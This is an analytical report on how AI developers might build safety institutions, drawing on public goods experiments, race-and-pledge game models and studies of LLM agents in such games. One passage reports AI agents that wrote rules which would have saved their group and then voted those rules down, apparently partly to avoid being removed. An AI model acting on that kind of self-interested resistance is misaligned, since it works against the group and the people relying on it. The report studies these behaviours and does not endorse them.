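The experiment kept the institution equally profitable at every group size. Each point in the pot produced 2.4 points in total, so each player received 0.6 points in a group of 4, 0.3 in a group of 8 and 0.2 in a group of 12. The minimum profitable size was therefore always half the group. If players had cared only about money, group size should have made no difference to how often they succeeded.

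| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum profitable size | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rounds in which an institution formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposals for which everyone had volunteered | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval when at least three quarters, but not all, had volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The printed instructions give the return in the largest groups as 0.15 points, which doesn't fit the stated total of 2.4 and looks like a misprint. If the students did play with 0.15, the institution was less profitable for them and the comparison with groups of twelve is unfair. Most of the decline had already happened in groups of eight, where the figures are consistent.

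About 20 per cent of players voted against every institution that covered most of the group but not all of it, though they nearly always voted yes when everyone had volunteered. Approval had to be unanimous, so one such player was enough to block an institution with partial coverage. The share of these players was about the same at each group size, but larger groups were more likely to contain at least one. About 42 per cent of the groups of four did, compared with 77 per cent of the groups of eight and 90 per cent of the groups of twelve.

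Unanimity was already difficult for three volunteers in Amsterdam, and it quickly becomes more so as a group grows. Suppose that each participant has a 15 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, and that all but one of the group have volunteered. The chance that *k* participants all agree is 0.85 to the power *k*:

| Participants | Chance that all agree | Individual yes votes in the experiment | Institutions approved in the experiment |
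|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (of 4) | 61% | 76% | 44% |
| 7 (of 8) | 32% | 70% | 12% |
| 11 (of 12) | 17% | 90% | 28% |

In the groups of twelve, 90 per cent of these individual votes were in favour, but the proposals still failed nearly three quarters of the time.

Repeated voting helped much less than it would have if objections came at random, because the same people tended to object every time. With random objections, a group with a 17 per cent chance of success in each vote would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. In the larger groups, rejection also put less pressure on the players who had stayed out. After volunteers rejected an institution that covered most of the group, an outsider volunteered in the next round 28 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent in groups of four.

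These students could not talk to one another, which may have made agreement harder for them than it would be for companies or governments. Detemple and Kosfeld also cite field research in which groups of 60 to 80 households were the most successful at organising collective action. This does not necessarily contradict their results, because an institution may grow larger as its success attracts members.

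### How many developers would have to join

No official list of frontier developers exists, and the count depends on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still matter. A narrow count might include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are American, and a group of five is close in size to the four-player groups.

That count leaves out the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which bring the total to nine. All four have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Adding Microsoft, the Chinese company ByteDance and the French company Mistral would make twelve. The count is rough, but an institution that covered every important developer would probably be closer in size to the groups of eight and twelve than to the groups of four.

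A company some months behind the frontier can still matter to a safety institution. If the members slow down, it has time to catch up. It also cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model once it publishes them, and users can remove the safeguards. An institution concerned with dangers that only the most capable models pose could perhaps begin with the leading companies, as long as it expected to need the others later.

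### Minimum participation and majority voting

A minimum participation requirement protects early joiners from bearing the burden alone. Such rules are very common in environmental treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, needed at least 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of 1990 emissions to take effect.

*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) compared three such rules. It used the Amsterdam game with a return of 0.4 per token, but the institution cost nothing to run and formed without a vote whenever enough players joined.

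| Rule | Institution formed | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four at first, then three if that fails | 53% | 12.4 |

The easier requirement did not produce more institutions. The differences in how often they formed were too small to distinguish from chance, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough from the start. Fewer players joined when they knew that the group could manage without them. If players had decided independently, these results would correspond to each joining about 87 per cent of the time when everyone was needed and about 58 per cent when three were enough.

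Gerber and colleagues conclude that the strict rule works best, which may well be right for four players but probably not for twelve. If players joined just as readily in larger groups, all eight members of a group of eight would join about 32 per cent of the time, and all twelve members of a group of twelve about 19 per cent. A strict rule also gives every participant a veto, including a developer that would prefer no institution. For AI, a requirement that named only the few developers without which the institution would be pointless might keep most of the benefit. Each would know it was indispensable, and a smaller company could not block the rest.

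Majority voting removes the individual veto. If each of 11 participants has a 15 per cent chance of objecting, a majority would approve an institution more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent under a unanimity rule. But someone has to make the losing side comply, and Detemple and Kosfeld point out that many groups lack an authority that can do so. The European Union could use majority voting for its emissions trading system because the Union's institutions already existed. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no such authority, and its members settled for voluntary targets without formal enforcement.

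Participants can also anticipate being outvoted, which gives them a reason not to volunteer. In an experiment that compared voting rules in groups of ten, more proposals passed when the option with the most votes won, but fewer people volunteered, and average contributions did not change significantly. Developers would probably also be less willing to volunteer if a majority of their competitors could vote to delay their releases. They might accept majority decisions on smaller matters, such as the format of a safety report.

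### Charging an entry fee

An entry fee can improve the mix of people who join an institution, even one that has too few members. *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutes* (Salahshour, 2021) models players who choose between two public goods games, one free and one with an entry fee. Neither game has any punishment, and the fee buys nothing. Only the players in a game share its pot.

Most free-riders choose the free game, so cooperators who pay the fee play mainly with other cooperators and can earn more than the free-riders despite the fee. The fee works best when the pot grows only modestly. If the pot grows a lot, the free game does better, because the fee mostly deters people who would have cooperated anyway. The fee also doesn't keep free-riders away permanently. As cooperators gather in the game with the fee, its returns rise enough to attract free-riders who are willing to pay.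 These free-riders lower the returns until the fee is no longer worth paying, and the cycle begins again.

This result depends on an assumption that fits AI safety poorly. In Salahshour's model, a player who doesn't pay gets nothing from the costly game's pot. But a developer outside a safety institution still benefits from the members' caution, and a fee would keep it out without denying it that benefit. A fee could also make the critical mass harder to reach. In the twelve-player game, raising the cost of membership from 1 point to 5 would increase the minimum profitable size from six members to eight.

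A fee makes more sense if the institution offers something it can withhold from non-members, such as shared testing tools or early warnings about attacks. Companies that mainly wanted to appear safe might then decide that membership was not worth the fee, but the institution would lose the chance to check those companies.

### Starting with a few founders

A small founding group needs fewer people to agree. If each founder had a 15 per cent chance of objecting, six founders would all agree 38 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for eleven. But in a group of twelve, six founders would each end up with only 11 points instead of 10, while each outsider would have 22. Nine founders would get 17 points each, and the outsiders 28. The groups of twelve in fact approved only 8 per cent of proposals that included less than three quarters of the group, although some of those proposals had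 too few members to be profitable.

An institution's success can also slow its spread. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2021) models many separate groups, each of which can adopt an institution to promote cooperation among its members. Stronger institutions promote cooperation faster but place a greater burden on the group, and groups imitate others that are doing well. When cooperative behaviour spreads easily between groups, those with weak or no institutions get some of the benefit without the burden. Other groups then copy them because they look successful, and cooperation declines overall.

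Something similar could happen in AI if the founders publish their safety methods. Outsiders could copy a useful test without joining the body that developed it. That would still improve safety, perhaps by a lot, but copying a test does not give anyone else a way to verify that the company ran it properly or acted on the result. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues suggest that change spreads best when the behaviour and the institution behind it spread together, for example through successful pilot programmes. A pilot in AI might offer other developers both the test and the outside checks.

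The founders still have to get through the period before the institution can fund itself. In the model of Powers and colleagues, the pool is empty until someone contributes, so the first monitors have to work unpaid. With the values used earlier, the pool can cover the necessary monitoring once half the group contributes. Contributions beyond that point create a surplus, which the group can use to repay the founders. Powers and colleagues also suggest setting aside a large share of the pool for monitoring at first and reducing that share once everyone cooperates.

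A company can plan several years ahead, so it might take such a risk, whereas players who only copy their neighbours never would. The founders of an AI institution could agree to charge later members higher dues until these have covered the initial costs. Waiting for others to go first would then be less attractive. But a developer already reluctant to join might stay out because of the higher dues, so the founders may have to accept that they will never recover all their money.

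## Pledges backed by penalties in a technology race

In the public goods game, a player who stays outside an institution benefits from the members' work but takes nothing away from them. AI developers may face a worse problem. If the first company to reach some technical goal takes most of the reward, a rival that skips safety work can leave careful companies with almost nothing. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this as a race between two teams. A later paper from the same group added pledges that teams can refuse, and penalties for teams that break them.

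### Two teams and a prize

In each round, both teams choose SAFE or UNSAFE development. A safe team advances one step and pays *c* for its precautions. (Here *c* is the cost of safety, not the running cost of an institution.) An unsafe team pays nothing and advances *v* steps, where *v* is greater than 1. The teams also share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speeds. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, a team's payoff for a single round is:

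| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*v* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | *vb*/(*v* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Unsafe development yields a higher payoff in every round, but most of the payoff comes from the prize *B*, which goes to the first team to finish. Teams that tie split it. A winner that developed unsafely faces a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

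Suppose the race is 100 steps long and the prize is 10,000. Two safe teams finish together and get 5,000 each, which is 50 per round, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe team racing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it if no disaster happens. The average payoffs per round are:

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe team with a safe rival | Safe team with an unsafe rival |
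|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

### Where safety is wanted and where teams choose it

At a 60 per cent risk, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, but each team earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 20 per cent, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so risk-taking is the better outcome in the model. At 90 per cent, a team with a safe rival earns more by staying safe too.

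Even at a 90 per cent risk, a team with an unsafe rival earns more by being unsafe, so either safe or unsafe behaviour could persist. To find out which prevails, Han and colleagues simulate 100 teams that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safety usually spreads if safe teams earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of both. At this risk, safe teams average 25.8 against that mix and unsafe teams average 11.5.

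If the prize is large compared with the market, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*, and safety spreads by itself when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, these boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. Teams face a dilemma when *r* is between the two, because they would be better off safe but drift into unsafe development. A team can't escape this by starting safe and then copying its rival's last move, because it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up.

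There are two reasons to doubt the claim that risk-taking is better below 33 per cent. First, the model averages payoffs per round, so finishing faster makes the same prize worth more. Over a whole race at a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams earn about 4,100 each and two safe teams earn 5,100, so risk-taking is better only if the teams can do something valuable enough with the time they save. Second, a disaster in the model harms only the team that caused it. At a 20 per cent risk, a disaster that did about 7,000 worth of harm to outsiders, which is less than the prize, would make safety the better outcome. Ignoring harm to outsiders may be reasonable for a faulty commercial product, but it leaves out most of the harm from the catastrophes that a safety institution would exist to prevent.

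### Penalising every unsafe team

The obvious response to the dilemma is to penalise all unsafe development. Han and colleagues add a type of team that always develops safely and slows down an unsafe rival from the next round onwards, though doing so also slows the team itself. In practice, the team might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

Suppose a penalty cuts the unsafe team's speed by 1 step per round and the punisher's by 0.3. The unsafe team slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, while the punisher slows from 1 to 0.7 and wins after about 142 rounds. The unsafe team loses the prize whether the risk of disaster was 5 per cent or 95 per cent. An effective blanket penalty therefore also suppresses risk-taking when the risk is low, even though two unsafe teams would then have earned 61.6 each instead of 51. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

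A regulator that knew the risk could reserve penalties for races above the 33 per cent boundary. But the risks of a new technology are often unclear until people use it widely, and by then it may be hard to control.

Penalties can help even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. If each loses 1 unit of speed, the punisher stops and the unsafe team takes about 200 rounds to finish. The delay reduces the prize's value per round, so safe teams that punish can compete successfully when the risk is above about 60 per cent, rather than 78. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses little compared with the target.

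The paper also tested rewards, in which a safe team speeds up another safe team by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewards did not suppress risk-taking in the low-risk region, but penalties usually worked at least as well in the dilemma. The paper therefore favours rewards when nobody knows the risk and penalties when it is clearly high.

### Pledges that teams can refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let teams decide before the race whether to pledge to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks it can face a penalty. There are five strategies:

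| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct when both have pledged | Conduct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Quiet pledger | Yes | Safe, but never punishes | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Unpledged safe team | No | – | Safe |

Enforcers and quiet pledgers act safely only when their rival has also pledged. At a 20 per cent risk, an open risk-taker gets 61.6 against an enforcer, because the risk-taker has not pledged and so both act unsafely. Two enforcers get only 51 each, so open risk-takers do better and spread. At a 60 per cent risk, two enforcers still get 51 each, but any race that involves an open risk-taker gives each team 30.8, so enforcers do better and spread. The same rule leads to risk-taking in the first case and safety in the second, without anyone having to measure the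 risk and write it into the rule.

The penalty is meant to deter cheats. At a 60 per cent risk, a cheat racing a quiet pledger gets 61 per round, while the pledger gets 0.6. Against an enforcer who gives up 0.3 to take 1 from the cheat, the cheat loses the prize and gets less than 2 per round. Quiet pledgers rely on enforcers to keep cheats away, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

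In the simulations, teams that openly took risks dominated when risk was low, and enforcers dominated in the lower-risk part of the dilemma. At higher risks, safe teams that had not pledged dominated. Compared with blanket penalties, optional pledges avoided over-regulation and reduced unsafe development in much of the dilemma. These results held when teams' tendency to copy success was ten times weaker or stronger. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows the same contrast across a range of speeds and risks.

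Teams may not need a penalty to resolve part of the dilemma. When the risk is above about 67 per cent, a team that knows its rival will be safe earns more by being safe too, so teams that plan ahead would mainly need reliable verification. Below that level, a pledge without a penalty encourages cheating, unless something outside the model, such as customers who reward safety, offsets the gain from it. The White House Accord has no penalty.

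Pledges work in the model largely because pledgers are willing to race unsafely against anyone who refuses to pledge. Anthropic's apparent unwillingness to slow down alone is a milder version of this threat. Carrying out the threat poses little risk to pledgers in the model because each disaster harms only one team. If a disaster would harm everyone, carrying out the threat would add to the danger the pledge was meant to reduce.

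### Peers or an institution as the enforcer

Han and colleagues also replaced the enforcers with an outside body, for which they suggest the European Union or the United Nations. This body slowed cheats by either 1 or 0.5 steps per round, and no team lost speed by punishing. The results were similar, although the smaller penalty worked less well in the dilemma. With *v* = 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 slows a cheat to the speed of a safe team, so the cheat can at best tie and still risks disaster.

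Punishment by an institution looks better than punishment by peers partly because the model ignores who pays for the institution. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) includes this cost. In its main comparison, people played in eight groups of five, and each person could contribute €0.50 per round to a pot that grew to 3.1 times its size. Players could pay €0.50 to fine a non-contributor €1 themselves, or pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that fined every non-contributor €1 for each player who had funded it.

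For the first ten rounds, only players who had not contributed to the pot faced fines. After that, contributors who had not funded the chosen form of punishment faced them too. Use of the police then rose, and a majority of the group funded it in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, while individual punishment almost disappeared. The arrangement was stable, but average earnings fell substantially. With full contributions and no punishment, each player would earn €1.05 per round, but a universally funded police reduces this by nearly half, to €0.55.

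Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the police expensive to see whether people would choose stability over efficiency. *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, by Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, found that most groups voted for formal sanctions when these were strong enough to deter free-riding and cost only about 10 per cent of the possible gain. When formal sanctions cost more, fewer people voted for them, and groups often chose to let members punish one another informally, with some success.

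Fining people who don't fund enforcement may not be the only way to keep it stable. In the model in *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), paying for enforcement in advance also signals to others that enforcement is coming. Without that signal, the punishing body is stable only if it also punishes those who don't fund it, and it can emerge only if participation is optional. A developer might send such a signal by paying for inspectors before a body had any other members, though rivals would need to believe that the inspectors could penalise someone.

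Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2017), in *When to Leave the Carrots for the Sticks*, note that punishment sustains cooperation better than rewards do. But people in the voting experiments were reluctant to accept punishment, and that reluctance is still an obstacle.

### When breaches are hard to see

In the pledge model, an enforcer sees what its rival did in the previous round. AI developers can't observe one another so easily, because a company could shorten its tests or ignore a bad result without outsiders noticing.

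Suppose a developer loses everything if it is caught cheating. When the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, a developer facing an honest rival earns 61 per round by cheating undetected and 51 by being honest, so a 17 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. At a 40 per cent risk, undetected cheating earns 91 and the necessary chance of detection rises to about 45 per cent. These chances are fairly low because fear of a disaster is already a partial deterrent. But deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that puts the risk at 10 per cent when it is really 60 will be deterred only by a chance of detection above 63 per cent. Detection also has to come before the race ends, because slowing a developer down achieves nothing once it has won.

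Inspectors need an incentive to inspect thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators. The scheme is compulsory, but a voluntary body that hired inspectors would face the same problem. In the paper's model, regulators first decide whether to invest in good detection methods. Companies observe that choice and then decide whether to be safe.

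If a government pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, the regulator earns nothing when its detection is good enough to deter them all. Suppose good methods cost 1 per company and the bounty is 2. A regulator that deters every company loses 1 per company, while one that doesn't use these methods breaks even.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have found. With a payment of 2, a regulator that invests and deters everyone now keeps 1. If a regulator doesn't invest, companies become unsafe, and the regulator loses its payment when the failure is discovered. Somebody still has to discover the failure, so the government itself needs to monitor the industry. A voluntary body would need some equivalent, such as a second team that rechecks a sample of inspections. Bova and colleagues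 also warn that overly generous payments can lead back to over-regulation where risks are low.

### When penalties are weak or pledging is costly

A penalty has to be large compared with the time cheating saves. If unsafe teams move three times as fast as safe ones, taking 1 off a cheat's speed still leaves it twice as fast as an honest rival. Nobody knows the right value of this ratio, *v*, for AI. Anthropic devotes a small share of its research computing to safety, which suggests a value close to 1, but delayed releases could add much more. Weak penalties are also a problem in the peer version, where some cheats survive in the simulations when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

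A low minimum safety standard can leave an AI product less safe than no standard would, according to a different model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In this model, two companies at different stages of the product's development each invest in performance and safety. Some stricter rules leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to keep to its plan. Both would choose to be bound by such rules, but they gain most when the rules cover both of them.

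The pledge model includes a cost of pledging, but the published results do not show how its size affects the outcome. At a 60 per cent risk, two honest pledgers gain about 20 per round over two open risk-takers, which could easily cover auditors and paperwork. At 35 per cent the gain is only about 1, and a pledge that cost as much as the safety measures would cancel it out.

Pledging also becomes riskier if a team has to bear the cost even when its rival refuses to pledge. A lone pledger then does worse than the teams that openly take risks, so pledging is worthwhile only if enough teams do it. With a cost of 1 per round and a 60 per cent risk, about 6 of the 100 teams would have to pledge. At a 40 per cent risk, about 22 would have to.

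The model has only two teams, so a refusal affects one rival. With nine developers, the pledgers would again have to choose between giving each company a veto and letting a refuser exploit the rest. Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work. They note that, without pledges, the conditions under which safety prevails on its own disappear as the number of teams grows.

Newer models vary the terms of a pledge. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) distinguishes strict pledges, which require cooperation, from flexible ones, which also let a player leave the game. In AI, a flexible pledge might allow a developer to abandon a dangerous project instead of finishing it safely. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models a third party that arranges the commitment and either rewards players who honour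 it or penalises those who don't.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises race models in general for focusing on winner-takes-all contests. AI companies can also share safety benchmarks or test one another's models, and outside scrutiny affects what they build. If second place is still profitable, a careful developer loses less to a rival that cheats, and a smaller penalty may be enough.

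### People and AI agents in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 players. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. The risk of losing everything rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

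At its main settings, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe choices about 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and about 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People's choices did not differ significantly between these two conditions. One reason may be that a single unsafe round is enough to win against a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, one unsafe round carries a 10 per cent risk and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. Real developers could also cut one corner at a decisive moment, but the pledge model excludes this option because its teams are either safe or unsafe throughout.

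A player's attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the rival's last move did. When a player had just been safe in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and the results are associations rather than proven causes. Still, the pattern fits the idea that early assurance about a rival could prevent a spiral of unsafe moves. The experiment did not offer players pledges or penalties, so it did not test the pledge model's central claim.

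AI models play the same race very differently. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. They also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, so its choices reveal little about how a company would reason.

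Other experiments let AI agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. In the human experiment it copied, many people initially avoided sanctions, but about 93 per cent had chosen the sanctioning group by the final rounds.

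| Player | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The models that reason at length before answering contributed less on average than the others, but all of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, the opposite of what people did.

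In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), allowing punishment slightly lowered AI agents' final-round contributions but raised people's by about 12 tokens. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish others in the next, so fear of retaliation does not explain the difference.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gave AI agents more freedom. Groups of five shared a fishery, wrote their own binding rules as short computer programs and voted on them. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Some of those rules would have removed members so that the remaining fish could support the others, which gave any agent that expected to be removed a reason to vote no.

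## Why a developer would pay

Caution can bring a developer sales, recruits and fewer lawsuits, and these private benefits don't have to cover its whole cost to change what the developer does. Askell and colleagues set out when it is rational for a company to be careful, given what it expects of a rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be careful, the company does better by being careful too when

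*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The letters have new meanings here. A careful company gets *a* if its rival is careful and *b* if it isn't, while a careless company gets *c* or *d* in the same two cases. Suppose the four payoffs are 10, 0, 12 and 4. A company then does better by being careless, however likely its rival is to be careful. If a careless company loses 3 through lost sales, lawsuits and resignations, *c* falls to 9 and *d* to 1, and caution is the better choice when the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. With a loss of 4, almost any chance is enough, but with a loss of 2 or less, caution is never the better choice.

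Private motives can therefore reduce how much a company has to trust its rivals, even when those motives are too weak to make it careful whatever its rivals do. Cooperation becomes easier when *p*, *a* or *b* rises, or when *c* or *d* falls. Askell and colleagues call these five factors, in that order, high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

### Customers who check the regulator

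Few customers can tell which AI product is safer, so few can reward safety through what they buy. Askell and colleagues compare AI models with aviation software, which consumers also can't evaluate directly. Waiting to compare accident records is little help if the first serious accident is irreversible.

They may find it easier to judge whoever checks the product. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators, where the regulator might be a private audit firm. A user gains from a safe product and may lose from an unsafe one. If an unsafe product does half as much harm as a safe one does good, adopting AI is worthwhile when more than a third of developers are safe. A developer earns the same revenue from either kind of product but pays extra to make a safe one, and it loses a penalty if it is unsafe and its regulator enforces the rules.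 Being safe pays when

penalty × share of users who adopt × share of regulators who enforce > extra cost of safety

With a penalty of 3 and an extra cost of 1, the product of the two shares has to exceed a third. In the basic version of the model, it never stays above that level. Regulators receive their funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not the regulators enforce anything, so they save money by not enforcing, and developers stop being safe.

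This changes if users know each regulator's record and refuse to adopt AI overseen by a lax one, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. Suppose the funding is 4 and enforcement costs 1. When all developers are safe, a regulator gains by enforcing as long as more than a quarter of users refuse AI overseen by lax regulators. Alalawi and colleagues find that such users can sustain effective regulation and safe products if enforcement isn't too expensive.

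These users keep the regulator honest, but they never reward a safe developer directly. If there is no penalty, developers don't profit from safety, however discerning the users are. A voluntary body that can't fine anyone would need customers to act on its verdict about each product, so that unsafe developers lost sales instead of paying fines.

Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's safety. Askell and colleagues cite a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Many of the people an AI accident could harm would likewise never have used the model.

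### Liability and insurance

The law can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that AI companies already have reason to train their models safely, partly because they face "significant liability" (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants courts to apply existing liability law before anyone writes new rules (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears*, 2026).

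Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Consider a company worth $100 billion with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but the company's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so a company that considers only its own losses won't pay for it. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse to trace to one company, and that courts may be too slow if AI advances rapidly.

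An insurer could strengthen the incentive by charging less to developers that let it inspect them. It would have reason to inspect carefully, since it would pay the claims. But insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophic AI accident. A policy also limits the payout, and the insurer loses nothing more from damage above that limit, just as a developer loses nothing more once it is bankrupt.

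Amodei thinks liability and regulation are both necessary. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him opposing any weakening of liability and arguing that compliance with an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. His position partly answers Huang, who suspects that talk of doom could help companies escape existing laws.

### Recruitment and resignations

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care how their employer behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his main example of a "race to the top", in which one company's good conduct pushes others to match it.

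The evidence is Amodei's own account of a strategy he favours. thezvi worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise practices they care little about, which would lead rivals to overestimate recruits' demand for safety. That overestimate might still help an institution to start, as players' overestimates of the fines did in the model of a group that pays its own monitors.

A developer may also pay to keep staff who would otherwise resign over safety. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that two Anthropic employees resigned shortly before Amodei published his September essay. One of them, the scientist Jacob Coxon, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might be unable to control. The other, Jon Benton, criticised AI companies for underinvesting in safety. Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful developer,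 so it has probably hired more people who would resign over safety than its rivals have. If so, this motive is strongest at Anthropic, though Anthropic may need it least.

Staff pressure is weaker when caution depends on what competitors do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the statement, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even people this senior appealed to the government, although one signatory, John Schulman, added that he would like the companies to start without waiting for it.

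### A shared reputation

An accident at one developer can turn the public and legislators against all of them, as Anthropic warned its investors. Suppose a serious accident anywhere would cost each of five developers $10 billion in lost business and new restrictions. A developer that reduces its own chance of an accident by one percentage point saves itself an expected $100 million and the other four a total of $400 million. It therefore has reason to spend up to $100 million on a precaution worth $500 million to the industry.

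Preventing a rival's accident is worth the same $100 million to a developer. Customers and recruits give it a reason to improve its own conduct, but the reputation it shares with its competitors also gives it a reason to care whether anyone inspects them. Shared reputation is therefore one of the few private motives for building an institution rather than just being careful. The largest developers have the most to lose, so they have the strongest reason to pay for one.

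A company depends less on the industry's reputation if outsiders can tell it apart from the others. But every company wants to look careful, including those that aren't.

### Costly signalling

A safety measure is evidence that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 5 to any developer. Hosting inspectors costs a careful developer 2, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless developer 8, because the inspectors will find problems that it must fix or see made public. The careful developer gains 3 and the careless one would lose 3, so outsiders can infer that a developer with inspectors is careful.

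Hosting inspectors does not show that a company is careful if the reputation is worth 10, because then careless companies will host them too. Signing a pledge that costs nearly nothing does not show it either. A donation of $100 million to safety research is expensive, but it costs a careless company exactly as much as a careful one, so it mainly shows that the donor is rich.

Askell and colleagues argue that companies should be willing to pay more for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate. But outsiders can easily misread such demonstrations. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* recounts that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because of the cybersecurity threats it posed. Forgone sales are a real cost, but customers could also take the restriction as a sign that the model was exceptionally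 powerful, and a careless company might do the same thing for the publicity. Huang made roughly this accusation against AI companies in general when he said, in remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, that they were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

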